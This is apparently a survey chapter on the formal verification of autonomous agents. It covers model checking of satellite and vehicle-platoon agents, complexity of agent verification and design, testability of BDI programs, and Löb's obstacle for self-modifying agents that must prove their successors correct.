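The largest example in the paper by Dennis and colleagues is a group of satellites that fly in formation in low Earth orbit. A ground station can contact such a satellite for only 5 to 15 minutes each time it passes overhead, so the satellite must handle many problems by itself. It has thrusters along the x, y and z axes, each with two fuel lines. If one line breaks, the satellite can switch to the other.

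The satellite's software has four parts. A physical engine contains the controllers that fire the thrusters. A continuous engine calculates paths. A reasoning engine, written in the BDI language Gwendolen, decides what to do. An abstraction engine converts measurements into facts for the reasoning engine (a reading of "fuel pressure 65.3" might become *broken(x)*) and converts its decisions into commands for the controllers. Dennis and colleagues verified only the reasoning engine.

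To do this, they replaced the other three parts with an environment that supplies arbitrary facts. They used the abstraction engine's code to list every fact the reasoning engine could receive: that the satellite is close to some position, that a thruster is broken, which fuel line a thruster is using, and that a path to some position is available. After each action, the environment chooses a combination of these facts at random, and the model checker tries every possible choice. The path's name comes from an algorithm and could be almost anything, but the reasoning engine only passes it on, so a single placeholder was enough.

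An arbitrary environment allows many runs that could never happen. If a property holds on all of them, it also holds on the real ones. But the satellite may also fail to reach its position on some run simply because the environment never delivers a path, so Dennis and colleagues put assumptions into the specification:

- Planning: □(A *request path* → ◇B *have path*)
- Execution: □(A *follow path* → ◇B *in position*)

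The property they checked was then

(Planning ∧ Execution) → ◇B *maintaining(middle)*

If every request for a path succeeds and every path leads to the right place, the satellite eventually believes that it is maintaining its position in the middle of the line. The table gives this result and some of the others, with running times on a laptop. It counts the states of the program combined with the specification's automaton.

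| Agent | Property, given suitable assumptions | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite, no thruster breaks | it takes up its position | 33 | 10 seconds |
| Satellite, only thruster x can break | it takes up its position | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| Satellite, all three thrusters can break | it takes up its position or believes that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 79 minutes |
| Leader of four satellites | they form a line | 1,381 | 18 minutes |
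| Leader of four satellites | after forming a square, they form a line | 3,333 | 65 minutes |

"Takes up its position" and "form" here mean that the agent *believes* this has happened. The second result needs two further assumptions, that changing the fuel line always works and that broken thrusters never make the satellite abort. Dennis and colleagues wanted to include the other two thrusters, but the extra assumptions made the automaton too large to build in a reasonable time.

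For a single satellite with all three thrusters, AJPF needed almost 0.3 seconds per state. This is extremely slow by hardware verification standards, but each step runs a BDI program in an interpreter on a special virtual machine. Dennis and colleagues call the slowness their most urgent problem.

Model checking found errors even after the team had tested the software in simulation, with a "gremlin" agent that caused hardware failures, and on physical models that people pushed off course. The agent had no plan for some situations, such as news of another broken thruster after the satellite had aborted its manoeuvre, or a repaired thruster breaking again. The programmers added plans for these cases.

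One formula for the leader is weaker than intended. The leader should never assign a satellite to two positions at once, but the printed formula only requires that a satellite assigned to the left is not assigned to both the middle and the right. A leader that assigns a satellite to the left and the middle would pass the check. Replacing "and" with "or" would correct the formula.

The results also assume that reasoning takes no time, because new facts arrive only when the agent acts. They do not cover cases where a thruster breaks while the satellite is still choosing a plan.

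### What the agent believes and what is true

Dennis and colleagues replace the usual safety property □¬*bad* with □B¬*bad*, meaning that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. A liveness property ◇*good* similarly becomes ◇B*good*. Their guarantee is that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe, but a satellite with a faulty sensor may still collide with its neighbour.

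They defend this restriction by comparing the agent to a human pilot or operator, whom it often replaces. One can ask whether a pilot made the right decision given the available information, even if an instrument was wrong. They also argue that a complete model of the real world would contain many hidden assumptions, which users of the result would struggle to extract.

The order of belief and negation in the formula matters. Dennis and colleagues paraphrase □B¬*bad* as the agent never believing that something bad happens, but that describes the weaker formula □¬B*bad*. A car without sensors never believes that it is too close to the car ahead, so it satisfies the weaker formula however it drives. It does not satisfy □B¬*bad*, because it does not believe that the distance is safe either.

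For a cruise-control agent, they used a formula that requires a positive belief:

□(A *accelerate* → B *safe*)

Another group had already proved, using equations of motion, that cars do not collide if their controllers follow certain rules. Dennis and colleagues wanted to show that their agent follows those rules even though it has other goals, such as reaching the speed limit. But the rules also require a moving car to brake whenever it is not at a safe distance. An agent that kept its speed at an unsafe distance would satisfy the formula above but break the rules, so combining the two results requires one more check.

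To prove facts about the world from an agent's beliefs, we need assumptions about its sensors and motors. In a simpler example, a robot searches a 3-by-3 grid for a person buried in rubble. AJPF verified that if the robot never believes it sees the person, it eventually believes it has been at each of the nine squares. We then assume that the robot believes it sees the person exactly when the two are on the same square, that its beliefs about its own position are correct, and that the person does not move.

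Suppose the robot never believes that it sees the person. By the verified property, it eventually believes that it is on the person's square, so it is really there. Its sensor then makes it believe that it sees the person, which contradicts the assumption. The robot therefore eventually believes that it sees the person, and because the sensor is correct, it has really found them. An automatic prover, the Logics Workbench, also found this proof. The proof fails if the person can move, because the robot and the person might never be on the same square at once.

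### Cars joining a platoon

Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning*, studied a system that was too large for AJPF and depended on time. In a platoon, a person drives the first vehicle and the others follow it automatically at fixed distances. A car that wants to join in front of car X asks the leader, which tells X to open a gap. When the gap is large enough, the leader sends its agreement and the driver of the joining car changes lane. The joining car then takes over speed control from the driver, moves closer to the car ahead, and finally takes over the steering.

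One requirement for the agent in the joining car is

□(G *join* → (¬A *change lane* W B *agreement*))

The car must not start changing lane unless it believes that the leader has agreed. AJPF can check this, but it cannot check requirements in seconds, such as how long joining takes. Kamali and colleagues therefore divided the specification into a part φₐ about the beliefs, goals and actions of individual agents and a part φₜ about timing. They used a different model checker for each:

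- AJPF checks φₐ for each agent's real program, in an environment model with no time limits.
- Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks, checks φₜ for the whole platoon. A small automaton that reproduces only the agent's inputs and outputs replaces each agent program.

They then proved that the complete system satisfies φₐ ∧ φₜ. Removing time limits from the environment model can only add runs, so any property AJPF proves without the limits also holds with them. The Uppaal model can leave out the agents' internal reasoning because that reasoning takes almost no time compared with driving. The argument works only if no formula combines timing with the agents' beliefs, as "within five seconds, the car believes that it has permission" does.

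Uppaal took less than three seconds to check properties of a platoon with a leader and three followers, including that a car joins within 50 to 90 seconds. The agent automaton used in these checks was based on 1,396 states generated by AJPF, which an algorithm and further simplifications reduced to 34. Kamali and colleagues then built the final automaton, with 29 locations, by hand. A mistake in this step could mean that the timing results don't apply to the real program.

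The agents' environment was also less general than the satellite's. Trying all combinations of perceptions and messages was infeasible, because even ten independent yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations after each action. Kamali and colleagues instead wrote automata for the vehicle and its communications that produce only plausible inputs. Verifying the agent with these automata took about 20 minutes, though they also mention 12 hours for some properties. They acknowledge that the verification does not show how the agent handles completely unexpected input.

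An early version of the environment model reported a successful lane change every time the agent asked for one, so AJPF never explored a failed lane change. The researchers discovered only in simulation that the agent had no plans for that case. Later, when they tried to add procedures for delayed messages, the state space grew so much that AJPF could not verify any property.

In *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time*, Kamali, Linker and Fisher (2018) divide the problem further by treating spatial questions separately as well. Bernardeschi and colleagues (2026) relax the guarantee by using statistical model checking in Uppaal, which estimates how likely a platoon is to have a property instead of searching every run.

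### vGOAL and faster model checkers

AJPF is slow partly because it runs real programs. Yang and Holvoet cite a comparison in which SPIN verified a property in 65 seconds and AJPF took nine hours. For their language vGOAL, an extension of GOAL, they returned to translation. Their tool uses vGOAL's own decision procedure to generate all reachable states, then passes the result to the model checkers NuSMV and Storm. They also prove that the generated model behaves like the original program, which addresses the old worry that a translation might not match its source.

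The example is a warehouse in which three real mobile robots carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to one drop-off station. The robots must avoid each other and keep their batteries charged, and their actions can fail. With one delivery for each robot, all from the same station, the model has 1,799 states. The tool generated it in 90 seconds and NuSMV checked it in 1.7 seconds. With three deliveries each, the model has 45,743 states and took almost seven hours to generate and 24 minutes to check. Most of the time goes into working out what the agents can do, so a faster model checker would help little.

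As a shortcut for robots with many deliveries, Yang and Holvoet suggest checking each robot alone with every kind of delivery, and then all robots together with one delivery each. With two kinds of delivery and three robots, the second check has only eight combinations. Any error found is a real error in the full system, but finding none does not show that the system is correct.

The progress property in their timing tests is also fairly weak. It requires only that the robots *can* finish their deliveries without errors, not that they will. The formula printed for NuSMV is weaker still, because it can be true even if an error is unavoidable on the way. Storm can also calculate probabilities. This is closer to what Dennis and colleagues had hoped for, such as a bound on how often an agent believes it is in a bad state when its sensors are right 98 percent of the time.

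AJPF is still used, however. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends it for robots because it checks the code that the agent will run, in advance and without slowing the agent down. The paper also suggests translating the verified formulas into ordinary language, so that people without training in logic can check whether the formulas match the requirements.

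### Comparing search with proof

Model checking is usually the better way to find mistakes. If the satellite has no plan for a second broken thruster, the checker reports a run in which that happens, and the programmer can replay it. After the programmer adds a plan, the checker can repeat the whole search automatically.

A search that finds no violation of the specification is harder to check independently than one that finds a violation. To believe the result, one has to trust the model checker, the interpreter and the virtual machine. A much smaller program can recheck a formal proof, although one still has to trust that the proof's axioms describe the agent.

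The main advantage of proof is generality. The search robot's specification lists nine squares, and a larger grid would need a longer formula and another search. The Uppaal results cover three followers, and although Kamali and colleagues note that the model can take more vehicles, each new number requires another check. By contrast, the proof about the Concurrent MetateM producer gives a limit on waiting, however many consumers there are. Shapiro and colleagues' termination theorem even covers every ConGolog program without unbounded loops, while a result from AJPF applies to one program and one list of possible inputs.

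The most convincing examples, such as the bounded Golog theories and the platoon, combine exhaustive search with proof. The search does the long case analysis that people are bad at, and the proof covers what the search had to leave out.

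## How the cost of verification grows with the environment

An exhaustive search may have to visit every state of a system, and the number of states usually grows exponentially with the number of things in the environment. Engineers call this state explosion. On an n-by-n grid, the vacuum robot has n² possible positions and four headings, and each of the n² squares is either clean or dirty, so there are 4n² × 2^(n²) states. The table compares the number of states with the number of actions the robot needs if every square starts dirty and it sweeps the grid column by column as before.

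| Grid | States | Search time at a million states per second | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 18,432 | 0.02 seconds | 25 |
| 4 × 4 | 4,194,304 | 4 seconds | 41 |
| 5 × 5 | 3.4 × 10⁹ | 56 minutes | 65 |
| 6 × 6 | 9.9 × 10¹² | 115 days | 89 |
| 10 × 10 | 5 × 10³² | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ years | 233 |

Many of these states never occur, because the robot leaves no dirt behind it. But on the 10-by-10 grid, it could still start with any of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) patterns of dirt.

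A verifier can often avoid the explosion by leaving details out of the model. Dirt on one square affects the cleaning of another only by delaying the robot. The verifier can therefore pick one square, record only whether that square is dirty, and let the sensor report either dirty or clean on any other square. This leaves 8n² states, or 800 for the 10-by-10 grid, and the check is repeated for each of the 100 squares. The smaller model allows some impossible runs in which the robot keeps sucking at another square forever, so the verifier has to add the assumption that sucking once is enough. Someone also has to prove that what is verified in the smaller model holds in the full one.

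The earlier proof by induction on the number of dirty squares avoids the counting. The only part of it that depends on the size of the grid is the claim that the rules lead the robot through every square. If the designer writes the rules for columns of any length, a second induction over the columns proves this claim for every n.

### Verification and design

The vacuum robot's environment is unusually orderly. In *The Computational Complexity of Agent Verification*, Wooldridge and Dunne (2001) studied how hard it is in general to decide whether an agent succeeds at its task on every run.

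In *The Computational Complexity of Agent Design Problems* (2000), Wooldridge identified achievement tasks (reach a goal state) and maintenance tasks (avoid every bad state) as two important classes.

The environment's function τ gives the possible next states for every history. There are infinitely many histories, so τ can't be written out as a table. Stewart (2003), in *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems*, therefore requires a program that computes τ in polynomial time, which means in time at most some fixed power of the length of its input. The environment also includes a number b, the maximum number of actions in any run.

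The design problem, whether any suitable agent exists, can differ greatly in difficulty from verification, even for the same environment and task.

### Where the difficulty comes from

A short proof by Laurence and colleagues shows why design is hard. Take a formula of propositional logic, such as

(x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃)

and turn it into an environment with the states x₁, x₂, x₃, *good* and *bad*. The agent has two actions, *true* and *false*. It starts in state x₁, and its action there gives the variable x₁ a value. It does the same in x₂ and x₃. After the third action, τ looks up the three values in the history. The next state is *good* if they make the formula true and *bad* if they do not. An agent that reaches *good* therefore exists exactly if some combination of values makes the formula true.

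Two of the eight combinations work for this formula, including (true, false, true). With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations, although the environment has only 102 states. Finding a combination that works is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete: a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, and every other problem with this property can be translated into satisfiability. Nobody knows a method that solves all such problems in polynomial time, and most researchers believe that none exists.

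The difficulty arises at the last step, where τ depends on the whole history. If the next state could depend only on the current state and action, the environment's states would have to record the earlier values. The obvious way to do this is to have a separate state for each combination of values, but this would make the list of states exponentially long.

Verifying a given agent in this environment is easy, because the agent has only one run and we can follow it. Verification becomes hard when the environment sets the variables. Suppose the agent can only continue, and at each step the environment may make the next variable true or false. The agent then succeeds on every run if and only if the formula is true for all combinations of values, so this kind of verification problem is co-NP-complete. A single failed run refutes the agent and is easy to check, but finding one may take an exponential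 search.

Design is harder still when the agent and the environment take turns. The agent must choose a value for x₁ such that, whatever value the environment gives x₂, the agent can choose a suitable value for x₃, and so on. This problem is PSPACE-complete. As in reactive synthesis, the agent needs a winning strategy in a game against the environment.

The winning strategy may also need memory. Suppose the environment sets x₂, the agent sets x₁ and x₃, and the formula is x₃ ≡ x₂. An agent that remembers x₂ can copy its value to x₃. A reactive agent responds only to the current state, so if that state contains no record of x₂, the agent always gives x₃ the same value and fails on some runs. Laurence and colleagues proved that deciding whether a suitable reactive agent exists is easier than the general problem, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, though still intractable. The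 answer is also more useful, because a table with one row for each state is enough to program a reactive agent. An agent with full memory may need a table of exponential size, so a proof that it exists does not mean anyone can build it.

### The results by type of environment

An environment is deterministic if every action has only one possible result. Verification in the following table assumes that the agent's program runs in polynomial time. In the two rows where the next state depends only on the current state and action, it also assumes that the agent ignores the history.

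| Environment | Verification, deterministic | Verification, nondeterministic | Design, deterministic | Design, nondeterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state depends on current state and action, all states listed | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| The same, but propositions describe the states | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
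| History matters, at most b actions | P-complete | co-NP-complete | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| History matters, no limit on actions | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

P-complete problems are the hardest among those that have polynomial-time methods.

The top two rows cover the same environments, written down in different ways. A list of the vacuum robot's states for the 3-by-3 grid has 18,432 entries, and searching it takes time roughly proportional to its length. A description in terms of Dirt(0, 0), Dirt(0, 1) and so on needs only a few dozen propositions, but the search may still have to go through all the states. The "polynomial time" in the first row is therefore of little practical use if the list itself is too long to write.

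Stewart also studied whether limiting the number of states and actions helps. His results are the same for achievement and maintenance tasks. In the last column, runs can have up to 2ᵇ actions, because an agent usually has to avoid bad states for a long time.

| States | Actions | Design, runs of up to b actions | Design, runs of up to 2ᵇ actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 2 or more | PSPACE-complete | NEXPSPACE-complete |
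| 2 | 2 or more | NP-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
| 3 or more | 1 | co-NP-complete | co-NEXPTIME-complete |
| 2 | 1 | P-complete | DEXPTIME-complete |

The problem is trivial with one state but reaches its full difficulty with only three states and two actions. This is because the history can store any amount of information, so the states only have to indicate which of two choices the environment made and whether the agent has reached its goal. The classes in the last column are the exponential counterparts of those beside them, and the problems in that column provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

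If there is only one action, there is essentially only one possible agent, so design and verification become the same problem. This makes verification co-NP-complete in nondeterministic environments. Stewart's introduction, however, describes the basic verification problem as PSPACE-complete. The difference can come from how hard it is to judge a run. The table assumes that it is easy to tell whether a finished run succeeded, as with achievement and maintenance tasks. If the specification is so complicated that judging a single run is PSPACE-complete, then so is verification.

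All these results are about the worst case. Stewart acknowledges that programs for NP-complete problems handle quite large practical examples well, but considers PSPACE-complete problems too hard for them. This seems too pessimistic, because model checking for linear temporal logic is also PSPACE-complete, yet hardware engineers use it routinely. They can do so because real designs have regularities that the worst cases lack.

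### What the halting problem and Rice's theorem rule out

The undecidability in the last row of the first complexity table follows from Turing's result about the halting problem. For any computer program, we can define an environment with two states, *running* and *halted*, in which the agent's only action is to wait. After the agent's nth action, τ simulates the program for n steps, and the next state is *halted* if the program has stopped by then. The agent reaches *halted* if and only if the program eventually stops.

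If an agent achieves its goal on every run, a search will still eventually confirm this. Each action has only finitely many possible results, so all runs reach the goal within some fixed number of actions. If the agent fails, however, the search may never end. For maintenance tasks, the search will always find a failure if there is one, but it may never confirm a success.

A problem can be decidable even when the agent runs forever. *Complexity of Conditional Planning under Partial Observability and Infinite Executions* considers planning problems in which an agent must maintain a condition forever or reach its goals again and again. Both problems are decidable, and neither is harder than reaching a goal once. Verification is undecidable in the environment with the simulated program because that environment's history works as an unlimited memory.

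Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to nearly all questions about what programs do. If a specification concerns only an agent's behaviour, and some agents meet it while others do not, then no algorithm can decide for every agent program whether the agent meets the specification. Suppose an agent A succeeds at an achievement task. For any program P, we can build a new agent that runs P to the end and then behaves like A. The new agent succeeds exactly when P stops, so an algorithm that could verify every agent would solve the halting problem. For a maintenance task, the same argument works with an agent that runs P and then enters a bad state, provided that an agent that never acts causes no harm.

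Neither theorem applies to individual agents. The vacuum robot has a correctness proof even though no algorithm can verify all agents. A designer can also restrict the programs in advance so that verification is always possible, as bounded action theories do for Golog.

Stewart faced a problem of this kind in defining an environment. His definition requires a program that runs in polynomial time, but by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can recognize all such programs. He therefore pairs each program with a number k and requires it to stop after at most nᵏ + k steps on an input of length n. Anyone can check that a program has a clock enforcing this limit, and every polynomial-time program has an equivalent with such a clock. However, programmers have to write their programs in a form that makes the time limit obvious.

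Whether a program will stop is undecidable in general, but every real computer has finite memory, so an exhaustive search can decide it in principle. In practice, there are too many states to search, a problem called state explosion. A single kilobyte of memory can be in 2⁸¹⁹², or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, different states.

### Can testing replace proof?

If proofs are so difficult, developers might prefer to test the agent thoroughly. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, calculated how many tests this would take for BDI agents. They counted a program's paths, which are the sequences of successful and failed actions it can produce. Under a long-standing criterion, a set of tests is adequate only if it covers every path.

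A BDI agent pursues a goal by choosing one of several plans, and a plan may contain further goals. When a plan fails, many BDI platforms make the agent try another. Suppose a goal has two plans, each with one action. The agent may succeed with the plan it tries first, succeed with the other after the first fails, or fail with both. Each of these outcomes can happen in two ways, depending on which plan the agent tries first, so there are six possible paths.

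Now suppose that a higher goal also has two plans, and that each plan contains two goals of this kind, with one action before the first, one between them and one after the second. This program has 2,946 paths. Adding another level in the same way gives about 25 trillion paths, although that larger program contains only 62 actions.

| Program | Paths if a failed plan ends the attempt | Paths if the agent tries other plans |
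|---|---|---|
| 3 levels, 2 plans per goal, 2 goals per plan | 742 | 2.5 × 10¹³ |
| 3 levels, 3 plans per goal, 3 goals per plan | 7.9 million | 3.6 × 10¹⁰⁷ |
| Workflow at the car maker Daimler, 57 goals | 1.1 to 3.5 million | 1.6 × 10¹² to 1.3 × 10²¹ |

The figures for the workflow depend on whether each of its lowest-level plans has one, two or four actions. Winikoff and Cranefield consider them underestimates, because the real plans were more complicated. To check their model of BDI execution, they ran two small examples on the commercial platform JACK and got exactly the predicted paths.

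They had not expected failure handling to make such a difference. Failure handling also makes the agents robust. If each action in the three-level program in the second row has a 5 percent chance of failing, the agent fails to achieve its top goal 72 percent of the time when it never tries another plan, but only 0.81 percent of the time when it does. This robustness makes testing harder in a second way, because unsuccessful paths outnumber successful ones but rarely occur.

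BDI programs are much harder to test by covering every path than ordinary programs are. Winikoff and Cranefield made the same calculation for ordinary programs without loops and found that a program with 62 statements has at most about 7 billion paths, and typical programs have far fewer.

A weaker standard would require only that each action succeed in at least one test and fail in at least one other. The program with 62 actions then needs at most 124 tests. But these tests can miss errors that depend on what happened earlier. In one of Winikoff and Cranefield's examples, an agent can go home by train, bus or bicycle. If it walks to the station, finds that the trains are delayed, and decides to cycle instead, the cycling plan fails if its bicycle is still at the office, even though both plans work when the agent tries them first.

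We also cannot tell from the number of paths how many tests it takes to find the errors, because thousands of paths may reveal the same mistake. A few well-chosen tests may then be enough. An experiment by Winikoff gives an idea of how well a few tests can work.

### A proof and 35 million tests

Winikoff (2010), in *Assurance of Agent Systems*, describes a robot that collects rubbish on a grid and takes it to bins. The robot keeps a record of how much rubbish is on each square, or that it has not yet looked there. Winikoff proved by hand that it eventually cleans the grid. His proof assigns a number to each situation by adding up

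- the units of rubbish on each square, according to the robot's record;
- N + 1 for each square the robot has not looked at, where N is the most rubbish any square contains;
- half the number of units the robot is carrying.

When the robot looks at a new square, that square's contribution to the total falls from N + 1 to N or less. Picking up t units subtracts t from the total and adds back t/2, and dropping them in a bin removes the remaining t/2. Moving leaves the total unchanged, but the robot never moves twice in a row. The total is always a multiple of one half and cannot decrease forever, so it eventually reaches zero. The proof works for grids of any size.

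Winikoff then ran the program on a 2-by-2 grid from 35,840,000 starting situations, which took just under 44 minutes. The robot failed in some of them. If its record wrongly showed rubbish on an empty square, the robot picked up nothing, the total did not decrease, and it kept trying forever. If its record wrongly showed a dirty square as clean, it never went there. The proof relied on the unstated assumptions that the record was correct and that there was at least one bin. Even the goal in the proof referred to the robot's record rather than the actual grid.

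He could have found these errors with far fewer tests. A hundred random starting situations revealed two of the four kinds of error that occurred on grids with bins, and a thousand revealed all four in less than half a second. Random tests are less reliable for finding rare extremes. In another experiment on the same grid, with correct records, the robot travelled an average of 6.2 squares and a maximum of 26. The maximum occurred in only 4 of 57,344 starting situations, so a thousand random tests would have about a 7 percent chance of including one. A developer who needs a guarantee that the robot finishes in time cannot rely on random tests.

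### Winikoff's view of formal verification

Winikoff concludes that formal verification has a key role but is too narrow on its own. He also considers testing insufficient, partly because one cannot combine the results of separate tests. If an agent must achieve one goal and then another, testing each separately may miss situations that achieving the first goal creates. One can combine separate proofs by showing that achieving the first goal always creates the conditions that the second proof assumes.

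Winikoff suggests connecting tests and proofs through intermediate steps. Developers first compare random tests of the program with an exhaustive run over small cases. They then run the same small cases on an abstract model, and finally compare the results with a proof about that model. Each step changes only one thing, so a disagreement shows where to look for the mistake. For the rubbish robot, this procedure revealed the hidden assumptions. He calls the approach tentative. It does not prove that the program matches the model in larger cases.

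Some of the most serious failures originate outside the program. Winikoff cites a study by Donald MacKenzie of roughly 1,100 computer-related accidental deaths up to 1992. Faulty interaction between people and computers accounted for more than 90 percent of them, and software errors for no more than 3 percent. The figures are old and are probably a poor guide to modern autonomous agents, which often act without an operator. But they support Winikoff's argument that a specification should cover the people who use the system as well as the software.

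He also points out that an agent in an unreliable environment cannot always succeed. A fair specification would require success only where it is possible, but this condition is hard to state, because the existence of a sequence of actions that leads to the goal is not enough. For example, a player may open one of two doors, and only one has a prize behind it. Opening that door wins the prize, but the player has no way of knowing which door it is.

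One way to state the condition is that some agent would succeed on every run, given what agents can observe. Part of the specification then becomes a design problem, which is to decide whether such an agent exists. Winikoff expected the corrected specification to be harder to verify, though he had not tried it, and the complexity results support him. In a nondeterministic environment with at most b actions, checking whether a given agent always reaches its goal is co-NP-complete, while deciding whether any agent could always reach it is PSPACE-complete.

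## Agents that must prove their successors correct

In the cases so far, people verified the agent. An agent that can write programs may have to do some of the verifying itself, because it can build another agent or rewrite its own code. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) considered agents that act only after proving that the action serves their goal. They asked whether such an agent can approve a successor that follows the same rule. They call agents that can do this "tiling" because each one builds another like itself, as in a repeating pattern of tiles. The straightforward formalization fails because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

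### What the agent has to prove

Suppose a deductive agent controls the gates of a reservoir and must keep it from overflowing. Let good(β) mean that action β serves this goal. Each action includes a time, as in "open gate 3 at noon on Friday". The agent reasons in a theory T, a set of axioms that includes arithmetic and a model of the reservoir. It performs β only after proving good(β) in T.

The agent now considers building a successor that runs on a faster computer and follows the same rule with the same theory T. Let does(β) mean that the successor performs β. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove does(β) → good(β) for every action β. The natural argument has three steps:

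1. does(β) → Prov(good(β)), because the successor acts only on proofs.
2. Prov(good(β)) → good(β), because what T proves is true.
3. does(β) → good(β), from 1 and 2.

Prov(φ) is the statement that T proves φ. T can express this because one can code formulas and proofs as numbers. Step 1 follows from the text of the successor's program. The agent cannot prove step 2 in general, even though the step looks harmless.

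The agent could do without step 2 if it could predict the successor's actions. The compiled vacuum robot, for example, has a table with 34 rows that anyone can check one by one. But the reason to build a faster successor is to find proofs that the present agent has not found. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) repeats Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean principle, which says that a theory of trust between agents must allow for cases where one agent cannot predict what the other will do.

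### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem applies to any theory T that contains enough arithmetic:

*If T proves Prov(φ) → φ, then T proves φ.*

T can prove Prov(φ) → φ, the claim that φ holds if T proves it, only if T already proves φ. If φ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, this claim amounts to saying that T is consistent, so a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

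The proof uses three facts about provability:

- If T proves φ, then T proves Prov(φ).
- T proves Prov(φ → ψ) → (Prov(φ) → Prov(ψ)).
- T proves Prov(φ) → Prov(Prov(φ)).

It also uses a sentence L that refers to itself, which one can construct with Gödel's methods. L is equivalent to Prov(L) → φ, so it means "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Each line below is a theorem of T:

1. Prov(φ) → φ, by assumption.
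2. L → (Prov(L) → φ), by the construction of L.
3. Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L) → φ), from 2 by the first two facts.
4. Prov(L) → (Prov(Prov(L)) → Prov(φ)), from 3 by the second fact.
5. Prov(L) → Prov(φ), from 4 by the third fact.
6. Prov(L) → φ, from 1 and 5.
7. L, from 6, because L is equivalent to it.
8. Prov(L), from 7 by the first fact.
9. φ, from 6 and 8.

### The Löbian obstacle

Let β be the action of closing every gate during a flood, so good(β) is false. If T proved Prov(good(β)) → good(β), then by Löb's theorem T would also prove good(β), and the present agent would be ready to close the gates itself. So if T proves only true statements, it cannot prove step 2 for β. The agent cannot rule out that its successor will find a proof that closing the gates is good.

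The successor may still be safe. An engineer who believes that T proves only true statements can go through all three steps and approve it, but the agent cannot do the same inside T.

Adding step 2 to the agent's axioms for every statement does not solve the problem. The enlarged theory's axioms state that whatever T proves is true, but they don't state this about the enlarged theory's own proofs, so the agent still could not approve a successor that uses the enlarged theory. To do that, the agent would need a theory T′ with axioms stating that whatever T′ proves is true. By Löb's theorem, T′ would then prove every statement, including false ones. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) calls this the self-endorsement hazard, in which a policy ends up endorsing a claim if it can prove that its endorsement would make the claim true.

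An agent can face this problem without building a new machine. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, observes that an agent about to modify its code cannot even affirm the soundness of the reasoning it already uses. An agent that leaves decisions to its future self has the same difficulty, because it will later act on proofs it has not yet seen.

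Self-trust can also lead an agent to violate a liveness property. Suppose the agent must make sure that a drain eventually opens. Each day it must either open the drain or prove that the drain will open later. If it could infer truth from provability, it could reason that tomorrow it will either open the drain or have a proof that the drain will open. The drain will open in either case, so the agent may wait today. If it repeated this argument every day, the drain would never open. Yudkowsky named this the procrastination paradox.

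### A descending chain of theories

A theory cannot prove its own soundness, but a stronger theory can. Let T₀ be the theory T, and let T₁ be T₀ together with the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every statement φ. T₂ adds the corresponding axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that acts on proofs in T₉₉, because the axioms of T₁₀₀ supply step 2. That successor can approve one that uses T₉₈.

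After a hundred generations, an agent is left with T₀ and cannot approve another successor in this way. Each agent also has a weaker theory than the one that built it, although the purpose was to build better agents. This weakening is less serious than the limit on generations, because the lost axioms might rarely matter in practice. Few questions about a reservoir depend on the difference between T₁₀₀ and T₉₉.

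Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman studied sequences of theories that continue beyond all the finite levels. For example, T_ω combines the axioms of every Tₙ. An agent that starts with T_ω can choose any finite level for its successor, perhaps T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, so nobody has to fix the length of the chain in advance. After that choice, each new successor must use a lower level than its predecessor. Starting at a higher level than T_ω allows more such choices, but the chain always ends after finitely many generations, because the ordinals that label the levels contain no infinite descending sequence.

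### One theory with a parameter

Parametric polymorphism lets all the agents use the same theory. The theory contains a symbol κ for an unspecified natural number instead of a definite level such as 100. If a successor proves a statement about κ, an agent may conclude that the statement is true of κ − 1. The goal must also depend on κ, as in "the reservoir does not overflow during the next κ steps".

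Every agent can then follow the same written rules, but κ still falls by one each time an agent trusts its successor. The agent gets a guarantee that the reservoir will stay safe for some finite period of unspecified length, but never a proof that it will stay safe forever. Weaver calls such constructions clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor". He also mentions two simpler ways around the obstacle. One agent can use its successor only to find proofs and forbid it to act, or a machine can restrict which parts of its own code it may rewrite.

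### Fallenstein and Kumar's implementation

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, implemented a related method in HOL4, a proof assistant from the same family as Isabelle/HOL. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version.

A simple design accepts an update only if the new version leaves the replacement mechanism unchanged and comes with a proof that it is safe until the next replacement. The designers need to prove only once that the proof checker is sound. The problem is harder when the system may also change its replacement mechanism, including the proof checker. The requirement must then cover the new version and every later version it might install.

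To deal with this case, Fallenstein and Kumar start from a copy of higher-order logic (HOL), the logic of HOL4, inside HOL4. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from Fallenstein's institute, MIRI, explains that Kumar and others had already defined in HOL4 what it means for a statement to be provable in HOL and what counts as a model of HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar's new software takes a statement φ and automatically proves a theorem of the form "if the inner copy proves φ, then φ", subject to an assumption about very large sets.

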